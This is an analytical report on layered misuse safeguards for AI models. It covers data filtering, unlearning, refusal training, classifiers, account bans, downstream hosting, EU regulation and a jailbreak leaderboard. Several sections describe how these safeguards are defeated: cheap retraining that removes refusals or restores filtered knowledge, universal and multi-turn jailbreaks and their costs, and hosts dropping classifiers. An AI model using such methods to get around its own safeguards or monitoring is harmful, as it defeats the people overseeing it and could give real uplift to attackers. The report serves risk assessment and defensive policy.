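A developer can change the model to limit what an attacker gains by getting past the classifiers and account checks. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, remove the knowledge after training, or train the model to refuse harmful requests. In AISI's uplift model, refusal training adds to the time an attacker needs to evade the safeguards, because they have to find a jailbreak. Filtering the data or removing the knowledge reduces how much help the attacker gets afterwards.

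These choices affect how much the deployment safeguards are worth. In the earlier example, ten groups a year attempt an attack, and a model's full help raises each group's chance of success from 1% to 5%, which adds 400 expected deaths a year. Now suppose filtering the training data halves that increase, so the chance rises only to 3%.

| Expected deaths a year added by the model | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
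|---|---|---|
| Every group gets past the deployment safeguards | 400 | 200 |
| 10% of groups get past them | 40 | 20 |

Filtering prevents 200 deaths a year if there are no working deployment safeguards, but only 20 if those safeguards stop 90% of groups. It therefore helps most with open-weight models, but attackers can also retrain those models. If half the groups restored the missing knowledge, the filtered open-weight model would add 300 deaths a year instead of 200. The estimate of 20 deaths prevented may also be too high, because groups skilled enough to get past the classifiers may be able to find the missing information elsewhere.

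### Refusal training

Refusal training changes how a model responds to certain requests but doesn't remove any of its knowledge, so deployment safeguards have to catch everything a jailbreak could elicit.

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tested how much protection refusals would give against someone who retrained the larger model (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly 0% while its general abilities stayed the same. The released model scored 0 on one set of questions about biological threats because it always refused. After training that also targeted biology, it beat the human expert baseline. Testing only the released version would have missed the ability that its refusals hid.

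Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing, so few people could repeat all of their work. Removing only the refusals costs much less, and people have already published versions of other open models that no longer refuse. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company released gpt-oss because even the retrained model fell short of OpenAI's "High" capability level, which for biology means meaningful help for a novice trying to create a known threat. The case for release therefore depended on what the model couldn't do after retraining, and hardly at all on its refusals.

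For a hosted model, refusal training is still a sensible first layer. It makes the model refuse some legitimate requests, but the developer can correct this later, or give vetted customers a version that refuses less, without training a new model from scratch.

### Removing knowledge afterwards

Unlearning is further training meant to erase particular knowledge from a finished model. It takes much less compute than retraining from scratch on cleaner data. If it worked fully, a jailbreak could not extract that knowledge, but in practice unlearning often seems to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

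Circuit breaking, a related technique, trains the model so that harmful material disrupts its internal processing but harmless material does not. In *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breaking did about as well as data filtering when testers simply asked questions, with similarly small effects on general ability. But the protection quickly disappeared when the researchers trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia text. A company that trains such a model on its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard without noticing. The same Wikipedia training did not restore the knowledge missing from filtered models.

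Knowledge removal therefore suits a hosted model that only its developer can retrain. In that setting, it reduces what classifiers have to catch, as long as the developer repeats the removal and the tests after every update.

### Leaving dangerous material out

*Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at AISI, the University of Oxford and the non-profit EleutherAI, is the most thorough public test of data filtering against misuse. The researchers had to filter more than 400 million documents, and it would have been too expensive to have a large AI model read them all. They first checked each document against a blocklist of about 6,000 terms that rarely appear outside discussions of the unwanted topics. About 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A small classifier then judged the rest. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power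 needed for training.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For one version, they removed every document the blocklist flagged, or 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. For another, they had the classifier review the flagged documents in the final phase. It cleared nearly half of them, so only 5.0% of documents in that phase were removed.

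To measure the effect, the researchers used a public multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model can score 46% on this test by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they showed no apparent loss of unrelated abilities.

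The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models further on text about the filtered topics. The models showed substantial resistance to up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers added after the main training, typically failed within a few hundred steps.

Other attempts at filtering have achieved less. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reduced a model's score on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The researchers also found that a classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to its value as a filter. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents made the results slightly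 worse when added as a second check, which they discovered only by training models on the filtered data.

For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused an existing filter for hazardous material and roughly halved the data from several biology sources. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. The two performed about equally well on biology, so the halving seems to have had no substantial effect, although the comparison is loose because the models differ in other ways. The result isn't surprising, since the half that OpenAI kept probably covers much of the same material as the half it discarded. Models trained on filtered data can range from those that score at chance to those with no measurable loss, so a risk estimate needs the test results.

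Removing individual words and phrases from training data may work better than removing whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested this using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while trying to preserve the closely related field of biology. On medical text, the largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent was about 1/30.

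These ratios may overstate the practical difference, because performance improves slowly as computing power grows. Even so, the largest model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. However, the method depends on accurate labels. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, and deliberately adding even a small number of further errors made the filter much less effective.

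### When the information is in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Filtering lowered scores when models had to answer from memory, but when the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well.

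Filtering holds up fairly well against retraining but fails when the prompt supplies the information. Models with circuit breaking tended not to give the answer even when the prompt contained it, but circuit breaking is weak against retraining. Combining the two protects against an attacker who can use only one of these methods at a time, and it also improved resistance to some other attacks. However, someone with a downloaded model can use both methods. When the researchers retrained the models and also supplied the text, none of the defences held, including the combination.

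On a hosted model that customers can't retrain, the deployment safeguards have to cover the gap. An input classifier has to read everything that reaches the model, including web pages and files the model looks up. The input classifier in the insurance example failed because it lacked this access. An output classifier has an advantage because it reads the model's answer, wherever the information came from.

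A fair objection to filtering the training data of hosted models is that classifiers good enough to stop a model from using dangerous text in its prompt should also stop it from repeating what it learned in training, so filtering would add little. How much it adds depends on the attacker, because someone who has to supply the right documents must first find and recognise them, which may be hard for a novice. *Deep Ignorance* adds that if a search tool can easily find the information, a person could use the same tool, so the model may not provide much uplift. That argument is reasonable for looking up facts, but it is less convincing when the model can explain a difficult paper or work out why an experiment failed, which are the tasks a novice would most want help with. As more models come with search tools, filtering is likely to stop a narrower range of attackers.

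### How long does filtering last?

Resistance to 10,000 steps of retraining is cheap to overcome. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of the retraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* took about ten hours on a single advanced chip and cost about $50. They conclude that someone with suitable data could reverse the filtering for less than $100. The true cost is higher if the run didn't restore all the missing knowledge, but ten such runs would still cost only about $500.

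*Deep Ignorance* similarly concedes that anyone able to run 100 steps of retraining can almost certainly run thousands more. The researchers expect obtaining good data to be harder, and note that the harmless dataset they used, together with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to make. Undoing a filter could therefore cost anywhere from tens of dollars to tens of thousands or more, depending on whether the attacker already has the right text. An attacker who could assemble that text might not need much help from the model.

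Maiwald and colleagues' October 2026 study tested protein language models, a case in which the data are easy to get. These models learn patterns in protein sequences and can predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. They help with legitimate research but could also help someone design a dangerous pathogen, and developers usually release them with open weights. The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

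Filtering became more effective as the models grew. From the smallest size to the largest, unfiltered models got much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Filtered models improved only 36% as much (95% confidence interval: 13% to 60%), but on other proteins they improved 99% as much as the unfiltered models.

But further training on the removed proteins restored almost all the lost performance, using only $47 to $79 of computing time even for the largest model. Further training on permitted, non-viral data also restored some performance, taking the largest filtered model 63% of the way to the unfiltered model's original score on one test. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* gained nothing from Wikipedia text, but Wikipedia is much further from the filtered subject. To learn whether ordinary adaptation will weaken a filter, a developer should test it with data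 from neighbouring fields.

The evidence on larger models is mixed. In the protein study, the 3-billion-parameter model needed three to six times as much compute as the 650-million-parameter model to fully recover its ability to predict viral sequences. Maiwald and colleagues think the compute required could become a real obstacle for much larger models. They also found that larger models needed a larger share of their original training data to recover, whereas Rathi and Radford found that the share fell with size. The results might differ because the studies used different kinds of model, or because Maiwald and colleagues trained every size on the same amount of data while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more.

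Rathi and Radford's results are also less favourable to document filtering than those of *Deep Ignorance*. For their largest model, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much data as undoing a leading unlearning method, while undoing the removal of individual tokens took 13 times as much. The more than tenfold advantage that *Deep Ignorance* reports for document filtering may therefore depend on the subject and on how much the filter removes.

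All of these studies used models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. O'Brien, who led the *Deep Ignorance* work, has since written that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe, and that he worries about companies treating it as if it were.

A risk estimate should treat the effort needed to retrain an open-weight model like the effort needed to evade a hosted model's safeguards, except that only one person may have to do the retraining. Anyone who restores the missing knowledge can publish the resulting model for everyone else to download for free. A published jailbreak has a similar effect on a hosted model, but the operator can respond with a fix.

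### What legitimate users lose

Filtering training data affects everyone who uses the model, whereas a false refusal affects one request. The losses fall mostly on people who work on subjects close to the filtered one. Rathi and Radford found that removing medical tokens slightly reduced performance on biology and had no effect on more distant subjects. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly reduced the model's knowledge of chemistry and biology. At the setting they chose, they measured no significant loss, but most of the harmful knowledge remained.

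A company that hosts its model can reduce this conflict by offering different capabilities to the public and to trusted users. Rathi and Radford suggest a filtered model for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users, which the developer could make by training the filtered model further on the missing material. *Deep Ignorance* suggests keeping one filtered model and giving trusted users access to a database of the sensitive information, which would make the model's ability to use supplied text an advantage.

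In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a third arrangement. They add small modules to the model, one for each sensitive subject, and direct most of what the model learns about a subject into its module. The operator can then switch a module off for most users. They tested this on an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Switching off a module worked about as well as leaving its subject out of the training data. One training run produced five versions of the model, at a fifth of the cost of training them separately. In a further series of models, the approach still worked at sizes up to 5 billion parameters.

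The modules also resisted retraining better than unlearning did, but the test was light. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge with about half a million tokens, around 1/600 of the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*.

All three arrangements move work from the classifiers to the account checks. Instead of judging every virology question from the public, the operator must decide correctly who counts as a virologist and notice when someone else is using a virologist's account. The switched-off modules also have to stay on the operator's computers, because someone who stole the complete set of parameters could switch them back on.

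### Which safeguards survive each kind of release?

The table applies these findings to four ways of releasing a model. The entries for customer fine-tuning (further training on the customer's data) and for licensed hosting are mostly deductions from how each safeguard works.

| Safeguard | Hosted by the developer | Hosted, with customer fine-tuning | Licensed to other hosts | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
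| Filtered training data | Survives, but doesn't cover information in the prompt | Mostly survives, unless customers train on the missing material or something close to it | Survives if the host doesn't retrain the model | Survives until someone trains the knowledge back in |
| Unlearning or circuit breaking | Survives | Fragile: even harmless training can undo it | Survives if the host doesn't retrain the model | Fragile |
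| Refusal training | Survives, but jailbreaks can get past it | Fragile, unless the developer checks the training data and retests the model | Survives if the host doesn't retrain the model | Offers almost no protection |
| Input and output classifiers | Survive | Survive, because the developer still runs them | Survive only if the host runs them | Lost |
| Account checks, monitoring and bans | Survive | Survive | Depend on the host | Lost |
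| Fixes after release | Possible | Possible, though each customised version may need one | Depend on the host installing them | Impossible for copies already downloaded |

Customer fine-tuning may weaken the protections inside the model, even though the classifiers stay in place, so the developer has to assume that a customised model will answer any question it can. Licensed hosting may leave the model unchanged, but the classifiers then depend on another company. A developer that measured its safeguards only under ordinary hosted access can't assume the result holds in either case.

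When a model's weights are open, an attacker can easily undo every safeguard in the table except filtering, and even filtering may take little effort to undo.

### When training weakens the safeguards around a model

The way developers filter training data can make later refusal training work better or worse. Rathi and Radford removed medical tokens from one model's training data and whole medical documents from another's, then trained both models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

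Rathi and Radford's explanation is that refusing is easy if the model only has to tell familiar material from unfamiliar. But their filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, because both were unfamiliar. Probes like the one in Anthropic's production system depend on such distinctions in the model's internal activity, so filtering could remove some of the information they use. The experiment used small models and medical topics, so it doesn't show that probes would fail on a large filtered model, but it is a good reason to retest them after changing the filter.

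Filtering could also make monitoring easier. Rathi and Radford argue that an advanced model without the relevant knowledge would have to reason at length to answer a dangerous question, which would give classifiers more text to examine. That benefit depends on the written reasoning reliably reflecting what the model is doing, and training can make it less reliable. OpenAI hides a model's written reasoning from automated graders during reinforcement learning (training by reward) so that it stays useful for monitoring. Even so, OpenAI reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. This concern goes well beyond misuse, because developers also use the reasoning to check whether a model is acting against their intentions.

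## What changes when another company hosts or modifies the model?

When people reach a model through another company's cloud or product, no single company controls the whole safeguard stack.

The developer controls training, so the model starts out with the same filtering and refusals everywhere. A cloud company that runs the model on its own computers controls the software around it and, depending on its contract, may run the developer's classifiers, its own or none. The application builder deals directly with the user and may know their name, employer and payment details, but it often knows little about the model's weaknesses.

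### How OpenAI divides the work with its customers

OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a page for firms that build on its models, describes one such division. OpenAI runs the classifiers and sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If a firm's traffic repeatedly reaches a high risk level, OpenAI returns errors and sends a warning. If the high-risk traffic continues, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole firm's access to the model.

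OpenAI doesn't know who the firm's users are, so it asks the firm to attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a code that stays the same across a user's requests. The firm makes the code by hashing the user's email address or username, which scrambles it in a way that is hard to reverse. OpenAI can then link one person's requests and block that person without learning who they are.

Identifiers are optional, but organisations have a good reason to send them. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which cover its specialised cyber models, OpenAI can suspend a whole organisation over one user's suspicious activity if the organisation doesn't send identifiers. If it does, OpenAI may suspend only that user, after warnings and human review.

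Blocking an identifier works only if the application can stop the person from returning under a new one. OpenAI asks firms to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* allows a session ID, which presumably changes at the next visit. In an earlier example, an attacker had a 1% chance per attempt of finding a weakness, and a ban after 20 attempts limited the total chance to about 18%. If the application lets that person register four more times, for another 20 attempts each time, the chance rises to 63%.

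OpenAI leaves some safeguards entirely to its customers. It decides who may use a cyber model, but a firm that connects the model to tools that act on real computer systems has to check that each proposed action is permitted, restrict network access and keep logs. OpenAI's test results can't include these checks because they are separate from its own safeguards.

### How modification raises risk

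*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, Centre for the Governance of AI, 2025) describes how modifying a model can raise risk by weakening safeguards or adding capability, either of which can happen by accident.

Deliberately weakening a model's safeguards is cheap, and the developer may not notice. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to make GPT-4 act on harmful instructions, and the service's checks did not detect it. In another experiment, fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data unintentionally weakened models' refusals.

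A company can make a model more capable by giving it tools such as a web browser, adding software that lets it work through a task in many steps, or fine-tuning it. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Davidson and others that measured such gains by how much extra training compute would produce the same improvement. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in compute, and many were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These gains were measured on benchmarks, which don't measure an attacker's chance of success. Still, a company that improves a model for biologists may also make it more useful to someone planning an attack.

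Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a modified model caused harm. They suggest this may be because it is hard to prove that the modification was responsible. The evidence shows that modifications can raise risk, but not how often they do.

### Why the companies' estimates don't fit together

Suppose a developer finds that refusal training misses 40% of campaigns, a classifier misses 5% of those, and account monitoring misses half of the campaigns that get past both. The joint failure rate is 1%. In the earlier example with ten groups of attackers, a model's full help added 400 expected deaths a year, so a model with these safeguards adds 4. The table shows how that figure changes when other companies leave out safeguards.

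| What happens downstream | Campaigns that get through | Expected deaths a year added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Every safeguard runs as tested | 1% | 4 |
| Nobody monitors accounts | 2% | 8 |
| Fine-tuning removes the refusals | 2.5% | 10 |
| The host leaves out the classifier | 20% | 80 |
| All three | 100% | 400 |

The middle rows assume that the remaining safeguards keep the same miss rates, which may be wrong. Without refusals, for example, more crude requests would reach the classifier, and it might catch a larger share of them.

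If a modification also doubles the deaths that the model's full help would add, every figure in the last column doubles. Hosting the model without the classifier would then add 160 expected deaths a year, 40 times the developer's estimate. The firm that improved the model and the host that left out the classifier might each think its own change was modest.

A downstream firm relies on safeguards that it can't easily test. If it sent thousands of harmful requests to measure the classifier's miss rate, its traffic would look like misuse and it could lose access, so it would have to arrange the test with the developer first. A firm that fine-tunes a hosted model also can't inspect the model's parameters, so it may not find out that it has made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

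The two companies may also count the same safeguard twice. An application builder might reason that only 1% of campaigns get past the developer's safeguards and that its own filter misses 10% of those, leaving 0.1%. But if that filter is another copy of the developer's classifier, it will probably miss the same requests, and the rate will stay close to 1%.

Double counting is harder to notice when a safeguard depends on both companies. An account ban stops someone only if the developer detects the misuse and the application keeps the person out. If the developer detects 70% of campaigns in time and the application keeps out 70% of the people the developer blocks, the ban stops 49% of campaigns and misses 51%. An analyst who listed detection and registration checks as two separate safeguards, each with a 30% miss rate, would multiply the rates and conclude that only 9% of campaigns get through.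 Each company might also put less effort into its part because it trusts the other, like the guards in Sagan's example.

### What each company has to tell the other

A joint estimate needs a single list that names each safeguard once, along with the company responsible for running it. The companies also have to exchange the information in the next table.

| Who has the information | What the other company needs to know | What goes wrong without it |
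|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which safeguards its risk figure includes, and how much each one misses of what the others let through | The other company drops a safeguard the figure depends on, or counts it twice |
| Developer | What the model can do without safeguards | Nobody can tell how much harm a missing safeguard would allow |
| Developer | Which modifications its tests allowed for | A customised model keeps a safety claim that no longer applies |
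| Host | Which classifiers it runs, and how strictly it sets them | The developer assumes protection that isn't there |
| Firm that modifies the model | What it changed, and which tools and data it connected | The estimate describes a less capable model |
| Application builder | How it links identifiers to people and keeps out blocked users | The estimate gives bans too much credit |
| All of them | Incidents, new weaknesses and changes to safeguards | The estimate goes out of date, and a fix reaches only some users |

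Williams and colleagues recommend several of these exchanges as voluntary practices. For example, developers would warn a downstream firm if its modification seems to have raised risk, and downstream firms would report incidents and update the technical documentation.

Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some of this information private, since a detailed list of weaknesses would help attackers. However, a miss rate and the test conditions reveal much less than the attack itself. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) suggest that developers can leave vulnerability details out of public documents, especially if auditors can see them. An auditor with access to both companies' results could calculate the joint estimate without passing either company's secrets to the other.

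Another approach requires less information sharing. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers build "buffers", or safety margins, into their safety cases to allow for the modifications that downstream firms are likely to make. The developer states the limits of the margin, and a downstream firm only has to show that it has stayed within them. In the example, a developer that lets hosts leave out the classifier would have to assume in its safety case that 20% of campaigns get through. That figure might be too high to justify release, in which case the developer would have to require the classifier. The weakness is that someone has to predict the modifications, and a margin wide enough to cover unexpected ones could rule out many useful products.

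### What EU law requires in late 2026

The EU's AI Act places most duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", usually the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider of a model with "systemic risk" must test the model against attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Releasing the model as open source doesn't exempt the provider from these duties.

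Providers must also give documentation to firms that build on their models. It covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements and training data. The Commission's list doesn't include the miss rates of safeguards or the conditions under which the provider tested them, so a firm could receive every item on it and still be unable to calculate a joint failure rate.

A company that modifies a model can itself become a provider under the EU AI Act, but this is rare. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the test, which the law blog Technology's Legal Edge summarises as a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission judges this case by case, but generally presumes such a change if the modification used more than a third of the original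 training compute. It expects most fine-tuning to stay below that level. The guidelines aren't legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

A compute threshold gives firms certainty and spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it is the wrong test for misuse risk. A firm could remove a model's refusals, or try to restore dangerous knowledge, with far less than the threshold of a third of the original training compute. If fine-tuning costs less than 1% as much as the original training, and cost is a fair guide to compute, it uses less than 3% of the compute needed to reach the threshold. The heaviest retraining in *Deep Ignorance*, an attempt to restore filtered knowledge, used less than 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. The Commission could still find a significant change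 in such a case, but the firm would have little reason to expect it.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models also focuses on the provider. Its Commitment 8 requires a provider to assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the commitment concerns who is responsible inside the provider, so it doesn't settle which of two companies must run a classifier.

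Another part of the code could give providers more information from hosts and application builders. The German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the EU's AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that an analysis of how people use a model can form part of monitoring after release and feed into the risk assessment. Providers would then have a reason to ask these companies for data they don't have themselves.

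Separate rules cover "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or critical infrastructure. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) notes that under Article 25(1), duties for these systems can pass to distributors, importers and deployers (organisations that use the system). But a system's high-risk status depends largely on its intended purpose, so a general chatbot wouldn't qualify merely because someone might use it to plan an attack. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

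Enforcement has so far followed the same pattern. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including through fines. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

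### Should the duties fall on the developer or on everyone?

The case for placing duties on upstream developers is mainly practical. There are few leading developers, they have money and expertise, and only they can filter the original training data. There are far more downstream firms. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for accessing and customising OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. A regulator would struggle to supervise all downstream firms, and compliance costs would fall hardest on the smallest. Many also lack enough access to the model to test it properly.

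However, a developer can't foresee every modification, and many of the controls that Williams and colleagues consider would be impractical for open-weight models. A developer liable for its customers' changes may forbid useful ones, or store more of their conversations to protect itself. Upstream rules may also leave the regulator unable to act against a firm that has deliberately removed the safeguards. Williams and colleagues point out that a developer could set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the rules forbid the parent company to do.

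Barrett and colleagues recommend that each organisation take on the risk-management tasks for which it has enough information or ability to act constructively, or substantially more than others in the chain. By that principle, the developer would measure the safeguards' miss rates, the host would prove that the classifiers are running, and the application builder would keep blocked users out. A task can still be missed if each company thinks it belongs to another, so the principle works only with the single list of safeguards described above.

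Williams and colleagues favour issuing voluntary guidance now, ensuring that any future regulation requires developers to address modification risks, and adding duties for some downstream firms if harm continues. Those duties would apply only to firms that modify an already regulated model and either knowingly weaken its safeguards significantly or have other reason to believe they may have raised the risk to an unacceptable level. These firms would have to register and show either that the developer's safety case still holds or that they have added enough protection of their own.

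This proposal fits the misuse problem better than a compute threshold, because deliberately removing refusals would count however little compute it took. It works less well for accidents, because a firm that weakens a model's refusals by training it on harmless data doesn't know it has done so and may have no reason to suspect it. For a hosted model, the developer could retest each customised version before deployment, which seems more reliable than expecting every customer to notice.

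Neither approach deals well with a host leaving out the classifier, which was the most damaging change in the worked example. The host trains nothing, so the Commission's compute threshold doesn't apply to it, and Williams and colleagues leave hosting companies to later research. A developer can close this gap for its closed models by requiring the classifier in the hosting contract and checking that it runs, but nobody has a similar contract with every company that hosts an open-weight model.

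## How much does one well-protected model help when others are weaker?

A developer that gets every host to run its classifiers still has no say over what its competitors release. Suppose one company's safeguards fail against 1% of attackers and another's against 60%. If the failures are independent, the chance that an attacker who tries both models gets past at least one company's safeguards is

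1 − (1 − 0.01)(1 − 0.60) = 60.4%

Halving the better company's failure rate only lowers the chance that at least one company fails from 60.4% to 60.2%, and withdrawing its model lowers it to 60%. Halving the other company's rate lowers it to 30.7%.

Correlation between layers in a stack can change the joint failure rate by a factor of a hundred, but correlation between the strong and weak models' safeguards hardly matters here. If everyone who can beat the strong safeguards can also beat the weak ones, the overall failure rate is 60%, and if nobody can beat both, it is 61%. When one route is much weaker than the rest, the overall failure rate is close to that route's own. Several fairly good routes can also give poor protection overall. If five models' safeguards each fail independently 10% of the time, an attacker who tries all five succeeds 41% of the time, and making one of them perfect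 only reduces this to 34%.

### When the weaker route gives less help

A weakly protected model adds risk only to the extent that it can give attackers the help they need, whereas this arithmetic counts every successful jailbreak as equally useful. In the earlier example of ten groups a year, a capable model's full help raises each group's chance of killing 1,000 people from 1% to 5%. Suppose each group tries that model first and, if its safeguards hold, turns to a second model whose safeguards fail 60% of the time. The table shows the expected deaths per year that the two models together add, assuming their safeguards fail independently.

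| Chance of success with the second model's help | Deaths added if the first model's safeguards fail 60% of the time | Deaths added if they fail 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (no use) | 240 | 4 |
| 2% | 264 | 63 |
| 3% | 288 | 123 |
| 5% (as good as the first model) | 336 | 242 |

Strong safeguards on the first model prevent about three quarters of the added deaths if the second model's help produces only a rise to 2%, but 28% if the second model is just as good as the first. Cutting the failure rate of the first model's safeguards further, from 1% to 0.5%, prevents at most 2 more deaths a year in any row.

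A competitor's weak safeguards are therefore a poor reason to relax good ones, at least while the competitor's model is less capable. The result in the bottom row is less certain, because if the same 60% of groups could get past either model, strong safeguards on one of two equally good models would prevent nothing.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, applies similar reasoning in a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if attackers could already do as much with existing models or tools, and three if it gives them roughly the model's full capability without safeguards. This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but, as with marginal risk, the baseline rises whenever a weakly protected model improves,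 so a jailbreak's score could fall to zero while the harm it enables stays the same. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

### Four leading models under the same attacks

In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues, working with FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, compared how well leading models from four companies resist misuse (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They assembled 1,000 attacks at random from 67 known techniques, and an experienced tester put together another 500.

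Timm and colleagues first tested each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it passed that round, on all 72. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of a domain's requests.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Average cost of finding one by random search | Cost for an attacker who needs one reliable jailbreak, excluding biology |
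|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 | $102 to $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 | $307 to $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The two cost columns differ because the average is all spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The last column allows for near-duplicates and the cost of checking that a jailbreak is reliable. Both are costs for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what an attack would cost. The totals come from FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

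The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound on the average cost of finding a working attack. It can be calculated because, if 1,000 random attacks all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would work. Timm and colleagues give the same bound wherever they found no working attack, so the bound can't be used to tell which of the two stronger models is better protected. It also applies only to attacks like those they tried.

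For catastrophic misuse, the biology results matter most, and they are more reassuring than the headline result. The test found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models, and so no weak model for an attacker to switch to. But Timm and colleagues may have missed some, because their automated graders overlooked a third of the biology answers that human reviewers counted as successful. If those misses were spread evenly, even a jailbreak that worked on every biology question would score only 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses can't be spread quite that evenly, because the same method found ten universal biology jailbreaks for an earlier model, Grok 4.3. Still, finding no universal jailbreak is weaker evidence in biology than in cyber, where the graders missed only 11%.

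The test also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a separate study of 15 closed models that compared single-message attacks with conversations in which the attacker adapts. Cisco reports that the success rate was higher in conversations for some models, rising from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 2.2% to 11.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. It fell for Amazon's three Nova models, so single-message and conversation tests rank models differently. Changing one setting altered another model's failure rate by 45 percentage points, so a single product can be much easier to attack under some settings than others.

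Cisco's percentages are for individual attacks, not universal jailbreaks, so they don't contradict FAR.AI's zeros. AISI's results are harder to reconcile with those zeros, because its testers found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round before release. The safeguards may have improved between the tests, but AISI's testers can also use methods that FAR.AI excluded. Attackers can probably still get through the strong routes in the table, though with difficulty.

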